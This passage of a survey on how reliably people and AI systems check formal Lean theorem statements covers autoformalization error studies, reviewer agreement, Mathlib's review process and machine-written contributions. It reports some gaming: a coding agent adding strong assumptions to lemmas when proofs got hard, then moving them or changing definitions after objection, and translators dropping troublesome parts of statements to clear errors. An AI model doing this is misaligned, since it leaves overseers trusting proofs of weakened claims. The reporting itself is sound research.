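| Semantic | A Lean type or operation behaves in a way the writer overlooked | 103 |
| Misrepresentation | The translation changes a quantifier or connective, or drops a hypothesis | 140 |
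| Implicit convention | The source relies on something that specialists take for granted | 23 |
| Reporting | The problem changed as people repeated it in the literature | 15 |
| Mathematical | The source contains a mistake or doesn't express what its author meant | 1 |

The first three types are translation errors and make up 87% of the fixes. A reviewer with the source text and a thorough knowledge of Lean could in principle have caught all of them. The errors still in the collection may be distributed differently, because automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove its statements, which tends to expose errors that make a statement false or trivial.

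Reviewers with little knowledge of Lean can find some errors by comparing the Lean statement with the problem it formalizes. One miniF2F problem is to find the maximum of an expression in three nonnegative integers that add up to 12. The original Lean version states only that the expression never exceeds 112. The same is true of 500, so this doesn't establish that 112 is the maximum. Another problem, from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to prove an inequality and determine when the two sides are equal. The Lean version left out the second part. In both cases the Lean statement is true but incomplete, so the reviewer has to check whether anything is missing.

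Misplaced parentheses are also visible, but easy to miss. In one problem, Paul Erdős asked whether the limit superior of f(n)/n (roughly, the largest value that the ratio keeps approaching) is infinite. The first Lean version put "= ∞" inside the parentheses, so that it applied to each ratio instead of the limit, and was corrected by moving one parenthesis.

Other errors look right on the page, and only someone who knows Lean's conventions will notice them. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction on them stops there, so 3 − 5 is 0. The claim "if m − n = 0 then m = n" is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 728 contains this condition on natural numbers a, b and n, where the vertical bar means "divides":

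```
a ! * b ! ∣ n ! * (a + b - n)!
```

If n were larger than a + b, Lean would treat the last factor as 0!, which is 1, and the condition would still be either true or false. The subtraction is harmless here because another part of the statement requires a + b to be larger than n. A reviewer has to know the rule, notice that it might apply, and then find the requirement that keeps it from applying.

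Lean similarly defines any number divided by 0 as 0. A miniF2F problem gives an equation with three fractions and asks for its positive solution. The original Lean version added three hypotheses saying that the denominators are not zero. Nobody would state these on paper, because the equation has no meaning if a denominator is zero. In Lean it still has a meaning, so anyone who omits the hypotheses has to check that the convention creates no false solutions. It creates none here, and the theorem remained true when Ospanov and colleagues removed the hypotheses as unnecessary help to the prover.

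With cube roots, the convention made a statement false. Another miniF2F problem supposes that r is a real number with

r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3

and asks for a proof that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. Schoolchildren learn that the cube root of −8 is −2. Mathlib defines powers of negative numbers in a way that fits its treatment of complex numbers, and there (−8)^(1/3) equals 1. Some negative values of r therefore satisfy the hypothesis but not the conclusion, and Ospanov and colleagues wrote a formal counterexample. The Lean text is a symbol-for-symbol copy of the problem, so comparing the two would never reveal the fault.

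A definition can also make a hypothesis impossible to satisfy. FormalConjectures once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by the first of these lines, and now uses the second:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every". No polynomial satisfies the definition, although its first line looks like a direct translation of "all coefficients are odd". Lean assigns a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. Any theorem that began "if f has odd coefficients" would therefore be vacuous, and a prover could prove it whatever its conclusion. A reviewer who read only the theorem would see the sensible name `HasOddCoeffs` and have no reason to suspect an error.

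A missing condition at zero had nearly the same effect on a definition from group theory. A group has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable in n steps from a starting element is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The first Lean version required this for every natural number n, including 0. When d is positive, the bound at n = 0 is 0, but the count is 1 because it includes the starting element. With the usual way of counting, the definition therefore excluded all infinite groups, which are the interesting case. The fix was to require n > 0.

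Wrong quantifiers can depend on text outside the theorem. Erdős Problem 944 asks whether certain graphs exist for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, a graph being a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some of them. These are the faulty and the corrected versions, with ∃ meaning "there exists":

```
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
∀ k ≥ 4, ∀ r ≥ 1, ∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r
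```

The first version uses a vertex set V that the file introduces before the theorem, so it requires suitable graphs on the same vertices for every k and r. The second version allows a different vertex set for each k and r, as Erdős intended. The reviewer can see the difference here because the two lines appear together. Someone with only the first line would have to wonder where V came from and scroll up to find out.

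Knowing Lean doesn't help a reviewer when the source omits a condition. One problem in a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. It is whether adding a member of one set to a member of the other must produce a composite number at least once. The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. At N = 1 both sets contain only 1, so the only sum is 2, which is prime, and the answer is trivially no. Green meant all sufficiently large N, and a number theorist would read the problem that way. A reviewer from another field could still have found the error by trying N = 1.

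Sometimes the error is already in the informal statement being formalized. A website that collects Erdős's problems printed "subgraph" in Problem 128, where one of Erdős's papers has "induced subgraph". (An induced subgraph keeps every edge between the vertices it includes.) Without the word "induced", the problem is trivial. For Problem 918, two papers from the 1960s disagree about whether a quantity must equal a certain infinite number or be at most that number. The discrepancy became clear only after people and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, had found trivial solutions. A reviewer who checked the Lean text against the website would have approved the statements of both problems. For Problem 728, the website's version lacked an upper bound on a + b and a restriction to small values of another quantity, which made the question too easy.

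In some fields, a theorem and the paper's explicit definitions do not always show what the terms mean. Browning and colleagues give the example of the Fourier transform, which may be an explicit function or a more general object called a distribution, depending on the context. A "solution" of a differential equation may likewise be an ordinary function that satisfies the equation at every point, or one of several kinds of weak solution that satisfy it only in an averaged sense. When the intended statement was unclear, the team asked the papers' authors.

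## How well do reviewers judge formal statements written by a machine?

Expert reviewers missed mistakes in statements written by people, and a machine's mistakes may be harder to notice. A system that translates mathematics into Lean usually receives the compiler's error messages and revises its statement until it compiles. This removes the mistakes that the compiler can detect but leaves mistakes of meaning, and it can introduce new ones, because changing or dropping the troublesome part of a statement is often an easy way to clear an error message. People also revise until their code compiles, but they usually know what the theorem is for.

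### What compiler feedback leaves behind

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured this effect on 227 statements from four university textbooks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translated them into Lean, with or without tools for searching Mathlib, getting a first draft from a specialised model, and reading Lean's error messages. A translation was accepted if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

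| GPT-5.2 with | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's error messages only | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| All three tools | 198 | 131 | 67 |

With all three tools, 87.2% of the statements compiled but only 57.7% were faithful by this test. Lean's error messages made the biggest difference, raising the share that compiled by 49.3 percentage points on average across the combinations of the other tools. Statements that compiled but failed the test of meaning made up nearly half of that gain (22.1 points).

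The error messages still nearly tripled the number of accepted statements, but among statements that compiled, which are usually the only ones a reviewer sees, the accepted share fell from 83% to 63%. The number of revisions might help a reviewer decide which statements to check most carefully. When the system had Lean's error messages, 83% of its runs of one or two steps ended in an accepted statement, compared with 11.5% of runs of 19 to 24 steps. The longest runs probably include many that never compiled, so the gap would be smaller among statements that did.

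These counts depend on the judgement of language models, so three people also graded the 67 translations in the bottom right of the table. By majority vote, they judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful. So at least 27% of the 198 compiling statements were wrong by human judgement.

One of the 54 concerns logarithms of complex functions. In the textbook, a differentiable function g on a region Z has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and g turns every closed loop in Z into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. For the second condition, the machine wrote that for every loop in Z there is some loop, starting at the right place, that can shrink to a point, but it didn't require this to be the image of the original loop. A loop that stays at its starting point always qualifies, so the condition is always true, and the theorem implies that every differentiable function without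 zeros has a logarithm. The function g(z) = z, on the plane without the point 0, is a counterexample. All three reviewers noticed that something was wrong and gave grades of 5, 4 and 3.

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, worked out how repeated revision can turn a good draft into a bad one. A draft with the right meaning is at risk only if some check sends it back for revision. The revision may then change the meaning in a way that no check covers or that the relevant check misses. The system may also keep a revision despite a judge's flag because it removes an error the prover reported.

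Adding a check can therefore increase the number of wrong statements that pass. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a system returns 70 correct statements and 10 wrong ones, and that a new check rejects a tenth of the correct ones and misses 40% of the wrong ones. If the sequence of drafts stays the same, the bounds of Xu and colleagues put the new number of wrong statements between

0.4 × 10 = 4 and 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 17.

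The upper figure applies if every correct statement that the check rejects is eventually replaced by a wrong one that passes. A human reviewer who returns statements to the machine for revision is also such a check, so the reviewer's false alarms waste time and may also lead to wrong statements replacing correct ones.

### How far reviewers agree

The three reviewers in the study by Zhang and colleagues had graduate training in mathematics or computer science, and two had co-written the paper. They also graded translations by the AI prover Aristotle of 60 randomly drawn statements, one of which was missing. Pairs of reviewers agreed in 75.9% to 91.1% of cases on whether a translation was faithful.

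Some of this agreement would happen by chance. If two reviewers each rejected 80% of translations at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 69 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed 70% to 75% of the time, though κ was only 0.12 to 0.27.

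Reviewer 2 approved the largest share of the 67 rejected translations (33%, compared with 27% and 13% for the others) but the smallest share of Aristotle's translations (62%, compared with 86% and 82%). The reviewers therefore can't simply be divided into strict and lenient. A project that relies on one reviewer, as many do, would get noticeably different results depending on whom it chose.

Some disagreements were about what counts as faithful. One exercise asks for a proof that the map from a group G to the product G × H that sends x to (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. "Injective" means that it never sends two elements to the same place, and "homomorphism" means that it respects multiplication. Aristotle wrote

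```
Function.Injective (MonoidHom.inl G H)
```

`MonoidHom.inl` is Mathlib's name for this map. Everything of type `MonoidHom` is a homomorphism by definition, so the proof of that half of the exercise is already in Mathlib, and the Lean statement includes only the other half. One reviewer gave the statement 10, while the others gave it 7 and 6, below the cutoff of 9. Both language models gave it 10.

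The reviewers all read the statement correctly. A reviewer who wants Lean to establish the whole claim can accept it, while one who wants the Lean theorem to pose the same exercise can reject it. The reviewers needed to agree on a standard beforehand, because rereading the statement won't resolve that disagreement.

A counterexample can settle other disagreements. Another exercise is to prove that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The reviewers scored its translation 10, 5 and 2. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but lacks the identity. The translated statement is therefore false, and the reviewer who gave it 10 was wrong.

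### Agreement on a wrong answer

Lean also exposed at least three unfaithful translations that the majority had accepted. The one from Aristotle's batch involves an infinite series b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … with sum t. In a textbook, this means the running totals approach t as one adds the terms in order. The Lean version assumes `HasSum b t`, which looks like a word-for-word translation.

Mathlib's `HasSum` requires more. The totals must approach t whatever order one adds the terms in, and a series of real numbers has this property only if it converges absolutely, meaning that it still converges when every term is made positive. The series

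1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

converges to ln 2 in the given order, but other orders give other totals, so `HasSum` is false for it. The textbook statement doesn't assume absolute convergence. The Lean statement does, and so it leaves out series like this one.

Two reviewers gave the translation 10, or practically perfect, and both language models accepted it. The third reviewer gave it 5 and was outvoted. Trying to prove the theorem would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the extra assumption only makes the theorem easier to prove.

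The other two mistakes make the statements false, so a failed proof might have exposed them. One translation leaves out the hypothesis a ≤ b. The other requires a group with the same structure as the integers modulo 2p under multiplication. No such group exists, because 0 has no multiplicative inverse.

Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because reviewers who trust the same familiar-looking name will agree on the wrong answer. *ProofLoom* (2026) relies on such agreement when it evaluates machine-written Lean on stochastic optimisation. A human expert and a language model grade each formalization separately, and a second expert looks only at the ones they disagree on. This saves expert time, but a mistake that both graders miss never reaches the second expert.

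Comparing Lean with ordinary mathematical prose may also be harder than comparing two Lean statements. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), two language models judged 9,022 machine-written Lean statements. They agreed 94% of the time on whether a statement matched the project's existing Lean version (κ = 0.84), but only 83% of the time on whether it matched the informal source (κ = 0.57). A reviewer of a new specification has no existing Lean version to compare it with.

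The human audits allow a rough estimate of the detection rate. Across both batches, the majority of reviewers called 60 compiling translations unfaithful and accepted three that Lean later showed to be wrong. If all 60 were real errors, the majority found at most 60 of 63, or 95%. But 54 of the 60 come from the batch that the language models had already rejected, where the errors were presumably easier to notice. In Aristotle's random sample, the majority found six errors, including the disputed homomorphism, and missed one, so the rate is at most 86%. Seven errors are too few to establish a rate, and both the reviewers and Lean may have missed others.

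This evidence doesn't show whether people miss more errors in machine-written statements than in human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues gave their reviewers only machine-written statements, while the audits of FormalConjectures and AnnalsChallenge involved different mathematics, reviewers and standards. In a fair comparison, the same reviewers would judge both kinds of statement for the same theorems, without being told which was which.

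### Whole textbooks

A textbook adds a further difficulty because its statements depend on each other and on conventions introduced many pages earlier. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject Mathlib barely covers. A language model then compared 95 of the resulting Lean statements with the book and judged that 40 (42%) diverged from it.

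Two of the authors checked 20 of these verdicts. They agreed with all ten approvals and with eight of the ten rejections. In both disputed cases, the model had misunderstood a normal Mathlib convention. If the same proportions held for all 95 statements, about 32 (34%) would be wrong. But the authors checked only ten approvals, so the model could have missed many errors that they didn't see.

Most of the agreed errors made the formalization cover less than the book. One definition in the book introduces three quantities, but the Lean version defined only one of them. Several theorems had assumptions that were not in the book. Another theorem covers matrices of every size, but the agents proved it only for sizes 1 to 7, each separately. Reviewers can find such omissions only by comparing the formalization with the book.

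A second language model judged the same project from an English translation of the Lean text, made by a model that had not seen the book. It found 40% of the statements divergent, almost the same share as the direct comparison, but the two methods agreed on only 73% of the individual statements. Similar error rates therefore don't show that two reviewers have found the same errors.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, describe a project in which people intervened much more. AI agents translated a logic textbook into more than 85,000 lines of Lean. Experts, all of them co-authors, spent about six person-months on corrections and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. These figures show how much work remained after the automated checks, but the 30% is not an error rate, because the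 experts may have rewritten some items for reasons other than errors.

Agents often missed standing assumptions, which a textbook states once and then relies on for a whole section. The resulting theorems compiled and looked reasonable, and the problem became apparent only when a later proof failed.

In a similar case, the agent's definition of a proof system left out two conditions on one rule. The rule lets logicians prove "A holds for every x" by proving A for an arbitrary y. One missing condition, which the textbook states at the very end of a long definition, is that nothing may be assumed about y. Without it, one could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the agent's definition because it was well-formed, even though the proof system it defined was unsound.

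Earlier checks also missed the omission. It surfaced when an agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem about the rule and could not determine whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert traced the failure to the missing conditions. In other cases, agents worked around a faulty definition and built more unfaithful statements on it, until the experts had to undo the definition and everything that depended on it.

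Using a definition in further proofs thus catches mistakes that reading alone has missed, but only if a later theorem depends on the part that is wrong. A safety specification may have few later theorems, perhaps only the theorem that the system satisfies it. It is also tempting to rescue a failing proof by adding an assumption to the theorem. Feng and colleagues include this among 13 kinds of unfaithful change that they collected from work committed to the project and later reverted.

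### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

More recent models translate much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 227 statements to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, without any tools. About 95% of the translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for its own translations without tools.

GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the compiling translations. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, reviewed those rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed the rest to mistakes by GPT-5.2, defects in the textbook statements, or both. Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and this procedure had missed about one error in six in a test against human grades. Lean proofs confirm some of GPT-5.2's mistakes without a reviewer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation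 and rejected the other's although Lean could prove the two equivalent. One of these pairs consisted of identical translations, which GPT-5.2 graded 10 and 2.

As with the hypothetical reviewer of 100 artifacts, rejections become less informative as errors become rarer. If a judge rejects 90% of wrong statements and 10% of correct ones, 79% of its rejections are right when 30% of the statements are wrong, but only 8% are right when 1% of the statements are wrong. Human reviewers may also become less attentive when errors are rare.

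Whether a translation should repair a flawed source statement matters more as translators improve and fewer of their errors are crude. Eighteen of the 227 textbook statements were false as written, had lost their context or used an undefined term. Two of these, about when a product of two spaces is compact, are false if one space is empty and the other is not compact. Opus added the missing condition that neither space is empty, while Astra translated the text literally. GPT-5.2 rejected the repaired versions and scored the literal ones 10. A reviewer could reasonably prefer the repair, but only if told that the machine changed the theorem.

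The figure of 4 in 54 covers only rejected translations, so it isn't the newer models' overall error rate. GPT-5.2 accepted another 378, which nobody reviewed. In the human audits of the older systems, 5 of the 116 accepted translations were unfaithful. At that rate, the 378 would contain about 16 errors, four times as many as the review found among the rejections. The newer models may well do better, but any errors among the accepted translations are ones the judge missed. Both judges missed the error in `HasSum`, as did two of three human reviewers.

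## How do proof-assistant communities review definitions and theorem statements?

Anyone who reads a Lean statement containing `HasSum` relies on Mathlib's definition of that term. Volunteers wrote the definition, and other volunteers reviewed it before it entered the library. Unlike graders in an experiment, these reviewers approve work that thousands of later results may use.

### From pull request to merge

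A contributor proposes a change to Mathlib by opening a pull request, a set of edits that others can discuss before anyone merges it into the library. Lean first compiles the library with the change, and programs called linters check it against the rules on formatting, naming and documentation. The project's software also posts a summary of renamed results and new dependencies, and assigns the request to a reviewer who has suitable expertise and time.

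Anyone may comment on a request. Members of a group of experienced reviewers can recommend it for merging, but only a maintainer can merge it. In his October talk *Growing mathlib*, Rothgang (2025) counted 53 or 54 reviewers (his slides give both numbers), including 26 maintainers. The mathlib community's *Mathlib reviewers* page listed only 44 names in June 2026, though it may have been out of date. Of the 4,986 merged requests that Rothgang examined, 1,659 had a reviewer's formal recommendation before a maintainer merged them. Several people may also have read the other two-thirds carefully, but these figures don't record that.

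This small group can't keep up with review requests. In a 2026 roadmap, the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library, put the backlog at roughly 300 requests and the median wait at around two weeks (cited in Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026, *MathlibPR*). It identified review as the main limit on Mathlib's growth.

The mathlib community's *Pull Request Review Guide* lists what reviewers should consider. Most of it has little to do with whether a statement is faithful:

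| Concern | Typical questions in the guide |
|---|---|
| Style | Do the spacing and names follow the conventions? |
| Location | Is this the right file? Does Mathlib already have the result? |
| Generality and design | Will the result cover known future needs? Is the definition convenient to use? |
| Fidelity | Does the description of each definition match the code? Does the work formalize something from the literature? |

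The guide lists whether a definition is "the best way to formalize the concept" as a very difficult question. Its advice on that question concerns convenience. For example, Mathlib defines a vector of length n as an ordinary list together with a proof that the list has n entries, while many introductions to Lean's logic build the length into the vector's type. Both definitions are faithful, but Mathlib's lets people reuse what the library already contains about lists.

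The demand for generality can make fidelity harder to judge. Mathlib covers vector spaces under the more general concept `Module`, so newcomers ask why they are missing. A reader who compares a Mathlib theorem with a textbook has to recognise the textbook's version as a special case.

Documentation helps with this. In one request, a contributor stated that five conditions on a family of functions were equivalent, in notation that even specialists would read slowly. The reviewer asked for an explanation in words, and the contributor added one that spelled out all five. Later readers can compare that explanation with the code and the literature. But they still have to read the code, because an incomplete explanation can mislead them, as it did Kaufman and Murali's programmers.

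Experienced reviewers notice more than a short guide can list, and those who know a field presumably ask whether a definition is right without being prompted. The merge records don't show how often they find a wrong one. Xie and colleagues examined 11,409 accepted contributions and, for 3,687 of them (about a third), recovered an earlier version that compiled but that the contributor changed before acceptance. Each change may have repaired a definition or only renamed a lemma. Even a full list of repaired definitions would omit the errors that reviewers missed, and nobody appears to have planted errors in Mathlib pull requests to measure how many reviewers catch.

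### Testing a definition

Reviewers have more reason to worry about a few lines of definitions than about a long proof, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs, however long or obscure, but accepts faulty definitions. A faulty definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, even though the text of those theorems stays the same.

In an example from economics, *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of machine-written Lean formalizations of research papers. One of its theorems is that a certain measure of error is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The Lean statement uses the library's own term, `JensenConvex`. A reviewer can easily confirm that the original paper claims convexity, but someone also has to confirm that `JensenConvex` means convex.

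Reviewers can check a definition by reading it or by proving things about it, starting with basic lemmas. For example, the sum of two convex functions should be convex, and if nobody can prove that, something is probably wrong. The Mathlib guide includes a question about whether new definitions come with lemmas, mainly because users need them, but the lemmas also serve as tests.

Worked examples test a definition on particular cases, such as whether a definition of convexity includes the function x² and excludes −x². Both kinds of example are needed because a definition can be too strict or too loose. The faulty definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients, which no polynomial satisfied, would have failed on a simple example such as 1 + x.

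A wrong definition can still pass many such tests. Suppose the library required the graph to lie on or below the segment joining any two of its points only at the segment's midpoint. This version gives the right answer for x², −x² and every other continuous function, and the lemma about sums still holds. Only some wildly discontinuous functions satisfy it without being convex. A proof that `JensenConvex` is equivalent to Mathlib's definition of convexity would rule out this mistake, because no such proof exists for the midpoint version. The reviewer would then need to trust only Mathlib's definition, which more people have read and used.

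For some concepts, mathematicians know a list of properties that only one object has. For example, the real numbers are, up to a change of names, the only ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. A proof that a construction of the real numbers has these properties shows that it is right, so the reviewer doesn't have to follow the construction.

Using a definition in later theorems is the least planned of the tests, but it was the one that exposed the unsound proof system in Feng and colleagues' project. It works best in a library whose parts depend heavily on each other. None of these tests would find fault with `HasSum`, because the definition is correct and the mistake was using it for a different concept.

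Contributors to the Liquid Tensor Experiment had to convince outsiders with tests like these. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze publicly asked for a formal proof of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he wanted more certainty about a difficult argument that few people had checked in detail. The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, a theory that Clausen and Scholze developed to combine algebra with topology. A team led by Johan Commelin completed the Lean proof in 2022.

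The final Lean statement of Scholze's theorem is only a few lines long, but it depends on many definitions, a good share of which the team had to write itself. A mathematician checking whether Lean had really proved the theorem would have had to trace them all. The team therefore added a folder of examples with Lean proofs of familiar facts about the main definitions. Someone who knows the theory but little Lean can read those facts and consider whether a wrong definition could satisfy all of them. This evidence is persuasive but falls short of proof, and nobody measured how many wrong definitions such a folder would expose.

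Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a collection called the Archive of Formal Proofs, which its editors run like a scientific journal. Authors submit complete work, which the editors referee and publish as a separate entry. Mathlib's contributors instead build one library whose parts must be compatible, so reviewers can insist that a newcomer use the existing definition of a concept. Authors in the Archive can build on earlier entries but have more freedom to write their own definitions. Shreyas Srinivas, a participant in Lean's online discussions, has described the likely result as "a jungle of poorly linked definitions and theorems". An advantage of parallel definitions is that a proof that two of them are equivalent checks each against the other, though someone has to write that proof.

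### Machine-written contributions

AI systems can now produce Lean code much faster than the reviewers can read it. Marcello Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, a thread on the community's discussion site, offered Mathlib a selection from about 28,800 lines that a group of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written under his direction. Within an hour David Loeffler, a Mathlib reviewer, had pointed out that many of the results duplicated existing ones and that others were not results at all. One entry carried the label "Fejér kernel identity", a formula from analysis:

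```
def FejerKernelIdentity : Prop :=
  ∀ (y : ℝ), 0 < y → ∀ (_x : ℝ), True
```

Using `def` with `Prop` names a claim without proving it. The claim here is that True holds for every positive y and every x. Lean compiles the definition even though it has only a sensible name and a comment describing the missing formula.

Paris replied that the collection also had 981 proved theorems and lemmas. He had deliberately left about 190 known results as unproved statements for the agents to work on later, and about 50 open hypotheses served as assumptions in other theorems. Some of these hypotheses had turned out to be false. That is more serious than the empty identity, because a theorem that assumes a false claim is vacuous, while assuming True has no effect.

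Commelin, speaking for himself and not for the maintainers, replied that AI systems produce code that looks useful and polished whether or not it is. He wanted such code to be shown useful in other projects before anyone asked Mathlib's reviewers to read it. In effect, definitions would have to be used in later theorems before a human reviewed them. This would save reviewers' time, but it would also let other projects build on definitions that nobody had checked.

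Earlier that month, in *sloplib*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2026) asked what would go wrong if AI systems maintained their own extension of Mathlib, with complete but badly written proofs. He thought that people would still have to verify the important definitions but that this would not take much time. Chris Henson, who mostly reads formal computer science, disagreed. Whenever he knows that an AI system contributed to a definition, he spends considerable effort comparing it with the informal version. Neither of them had measurements. They may both be right about their own fields, since models of computer systems often lack the textbook definitions that standard objects in number theory have.

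In the same discussion, Srinivas described trying to formalize a well-known impossibility theorem about distributed computing with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The initial definitions went smoothly, but when the proofs became hard, the agent added very strong assumptions to the lemmas. After he objected, it moved the assumptions elsewhere or changed the definitions. A review of the initial definitions alone would therefore not have covered the final version.

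Several groups have proposed separate libraries to keep this material out of Mathlib's queue. Kim Morrison and Commelin drafted one called "merely-true" in late 2025, but had not launched it by February 2026. The blogger thequantummilkman reproduces its rules in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. Contributions from approved accounts would enter automatically, without human review, once they compiled without unproved steps or new axioms. These rules would keep out invalid proofs, but they would still admit `FejerKernelIdentity`. In *Tau Ceti*, from the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, humans direct and review the roadmaps, and AI systems write and maintain all the Lean code, subject to adversarial review. How well this protects the definitions will depend on how detailed the roadmaps are.

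AI systems could also help with reviewing. *botbaki* (Morrison, 2026) presents a bot that comments on pull requests to Mathlib. When Sébastien Gouëzel, another reviewer, tried it on one pull request, it found two real mistakes and made two bad suggestions. The mistakes were a misnamed lemma and a repeated command, so the trial didn't test whether the bot can find a wrong definition.

Xie and colleagues ran a much larger test, giving AI agents 500 accepted versions of Mathlib contributions and 500 versions that compiled but were later revised or never merged. With the fullest information, Codex running GPT-5.4 approved 92% of the accepted versions but recognised only 12% of the others as not ready. These rates average 52%, hardly better than the 50% from approving everything. Codex rejected only about 83 of the 1,000 versions, but roughly 60 of those rejections were correct, so its objections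 were worth reading. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, also recognised 12% of the versions that were not ready, and it failed to return a usable answer in 44% of cases.

Newer models may do better, but a high score on this test would not show that a model can judge fidelity. The eight criteria in the agents' instructions cover things like documentation, names, imports and overlap with existing results. No human reviewers took the test. Some of the rejected versions may have looked acceptable, particularly where a contributor lost interest.

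### Keeping a record of who checked what

Garg's library lets authors who don't know Lean have their own papers formalized. By July 2026 it held 20 fully formalized papers, 14 of them his own, and nearly a million lines of Lean, none of which he had written himself. To keep the review manageable, each paper has one short file with only its definitions and theorem statements. A dashboard shows each Lean statement next to the original, along with a translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics by a language model that hasn't seen the paper. The reviewer marks whether the Lean statement matches the original. The system stores that judgement with the reviewer's name, the time and a hash, a short code computed from the Lean text that changes if anyone edits that text.

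Such records would help measure how well people review if several people judged the same statements, because errors exposed by later use could be traced to the reviewers who missed them. Garg says people have made little use of the dashboard so far. A language model makes most of the judgements instead, and because the same kind of agent writes the Lean, both may misunderstand a statement in the same way. Garg reports that mistranslated statements are the most common problem the project has found.

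The people who know what the papers mean often can't read Lean. This is a bigger obstacle than money, since formalizing a paper takes about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. Garg, for example, says he can't easily tell whether the library's definition of Thompson sampling is right. Thompson sampling chooses between options with uncertain rewards by drawing one possible set of rewards at random according to current beliefs, then picking the option that is best in that draw. The Lean definition represents these beliefs as a `PMF` (probability mass function), which can only assign probability to a countable set of possibilities, so it excludes bell curves and other commonly used continuous distributions. It also requires a fixed choice when two options tie, so ties can't be broken at random. These restrictions may not matter for a particular paper, but an author who can't read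 the definition wouldn't know to check whether they do.

In a separate project with the same name, by Bei and colleagues, a Lean expert writes the major definitions and statements, and language models help with the proofs. This project grows more slowly, but its users can hold a human author responsible for each definition.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This raised, on a much larger scale, the question of who checks the statements. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Buzzard found a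 formal verification for only one of the thirty manuscripts he looked at in his own area.

It is not publicly clear who, if anyone, compared the Lean statements with the theorems in the manuscripts. People at OpenAI may have done it, or the company may have left it to a model. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to release the work, which is a different task from reading hundreds of formal statements. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the panel has not endorsed the findings.

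An earlier release suggests the second possibility. OpenAI had published ten results in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model itself formalized the arguments in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the files give their review status as "agent-reviewed". They also list the twelve main Lean statements, with each one's location and axioms, so an outside mathematician can find what needs checking without searching the whole project.

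At least one outside team, led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, has compared an OpenAI formalization with the paper it accompanied. The formalization was of the company's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the team showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem holds, but the kernel has not checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

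## What share of defects do code reviewers find?

No one knows what share of errors Mathlib's reviewers find, but software engineers have measured detection rates on ordinary programs since the 1970s by giving reviewers code whose faults the engineers already knew. Few of the programs were scientific, but the results are a starting point for judging how well people review model code.

### Programs with known faults

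Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students on four short programs with a total of 34 faults. The professionals developed ground-support software for satellites at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. At least 19 of the faults were mistakes programmers made while writing the code, so the results depend less than usual on how realistic the seeded faults were.

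Each participant checked three programs, using a different method for each. For code reading, they described what each small piece of the program did, combined these descriptions into one for the whole program, and compared it with the specification. For functional testing, they used the specification to choose inputs, ran the program and checked its output. For structural testing, they chose inputs that would run every statement in the code, and saw the specification only afterwards.

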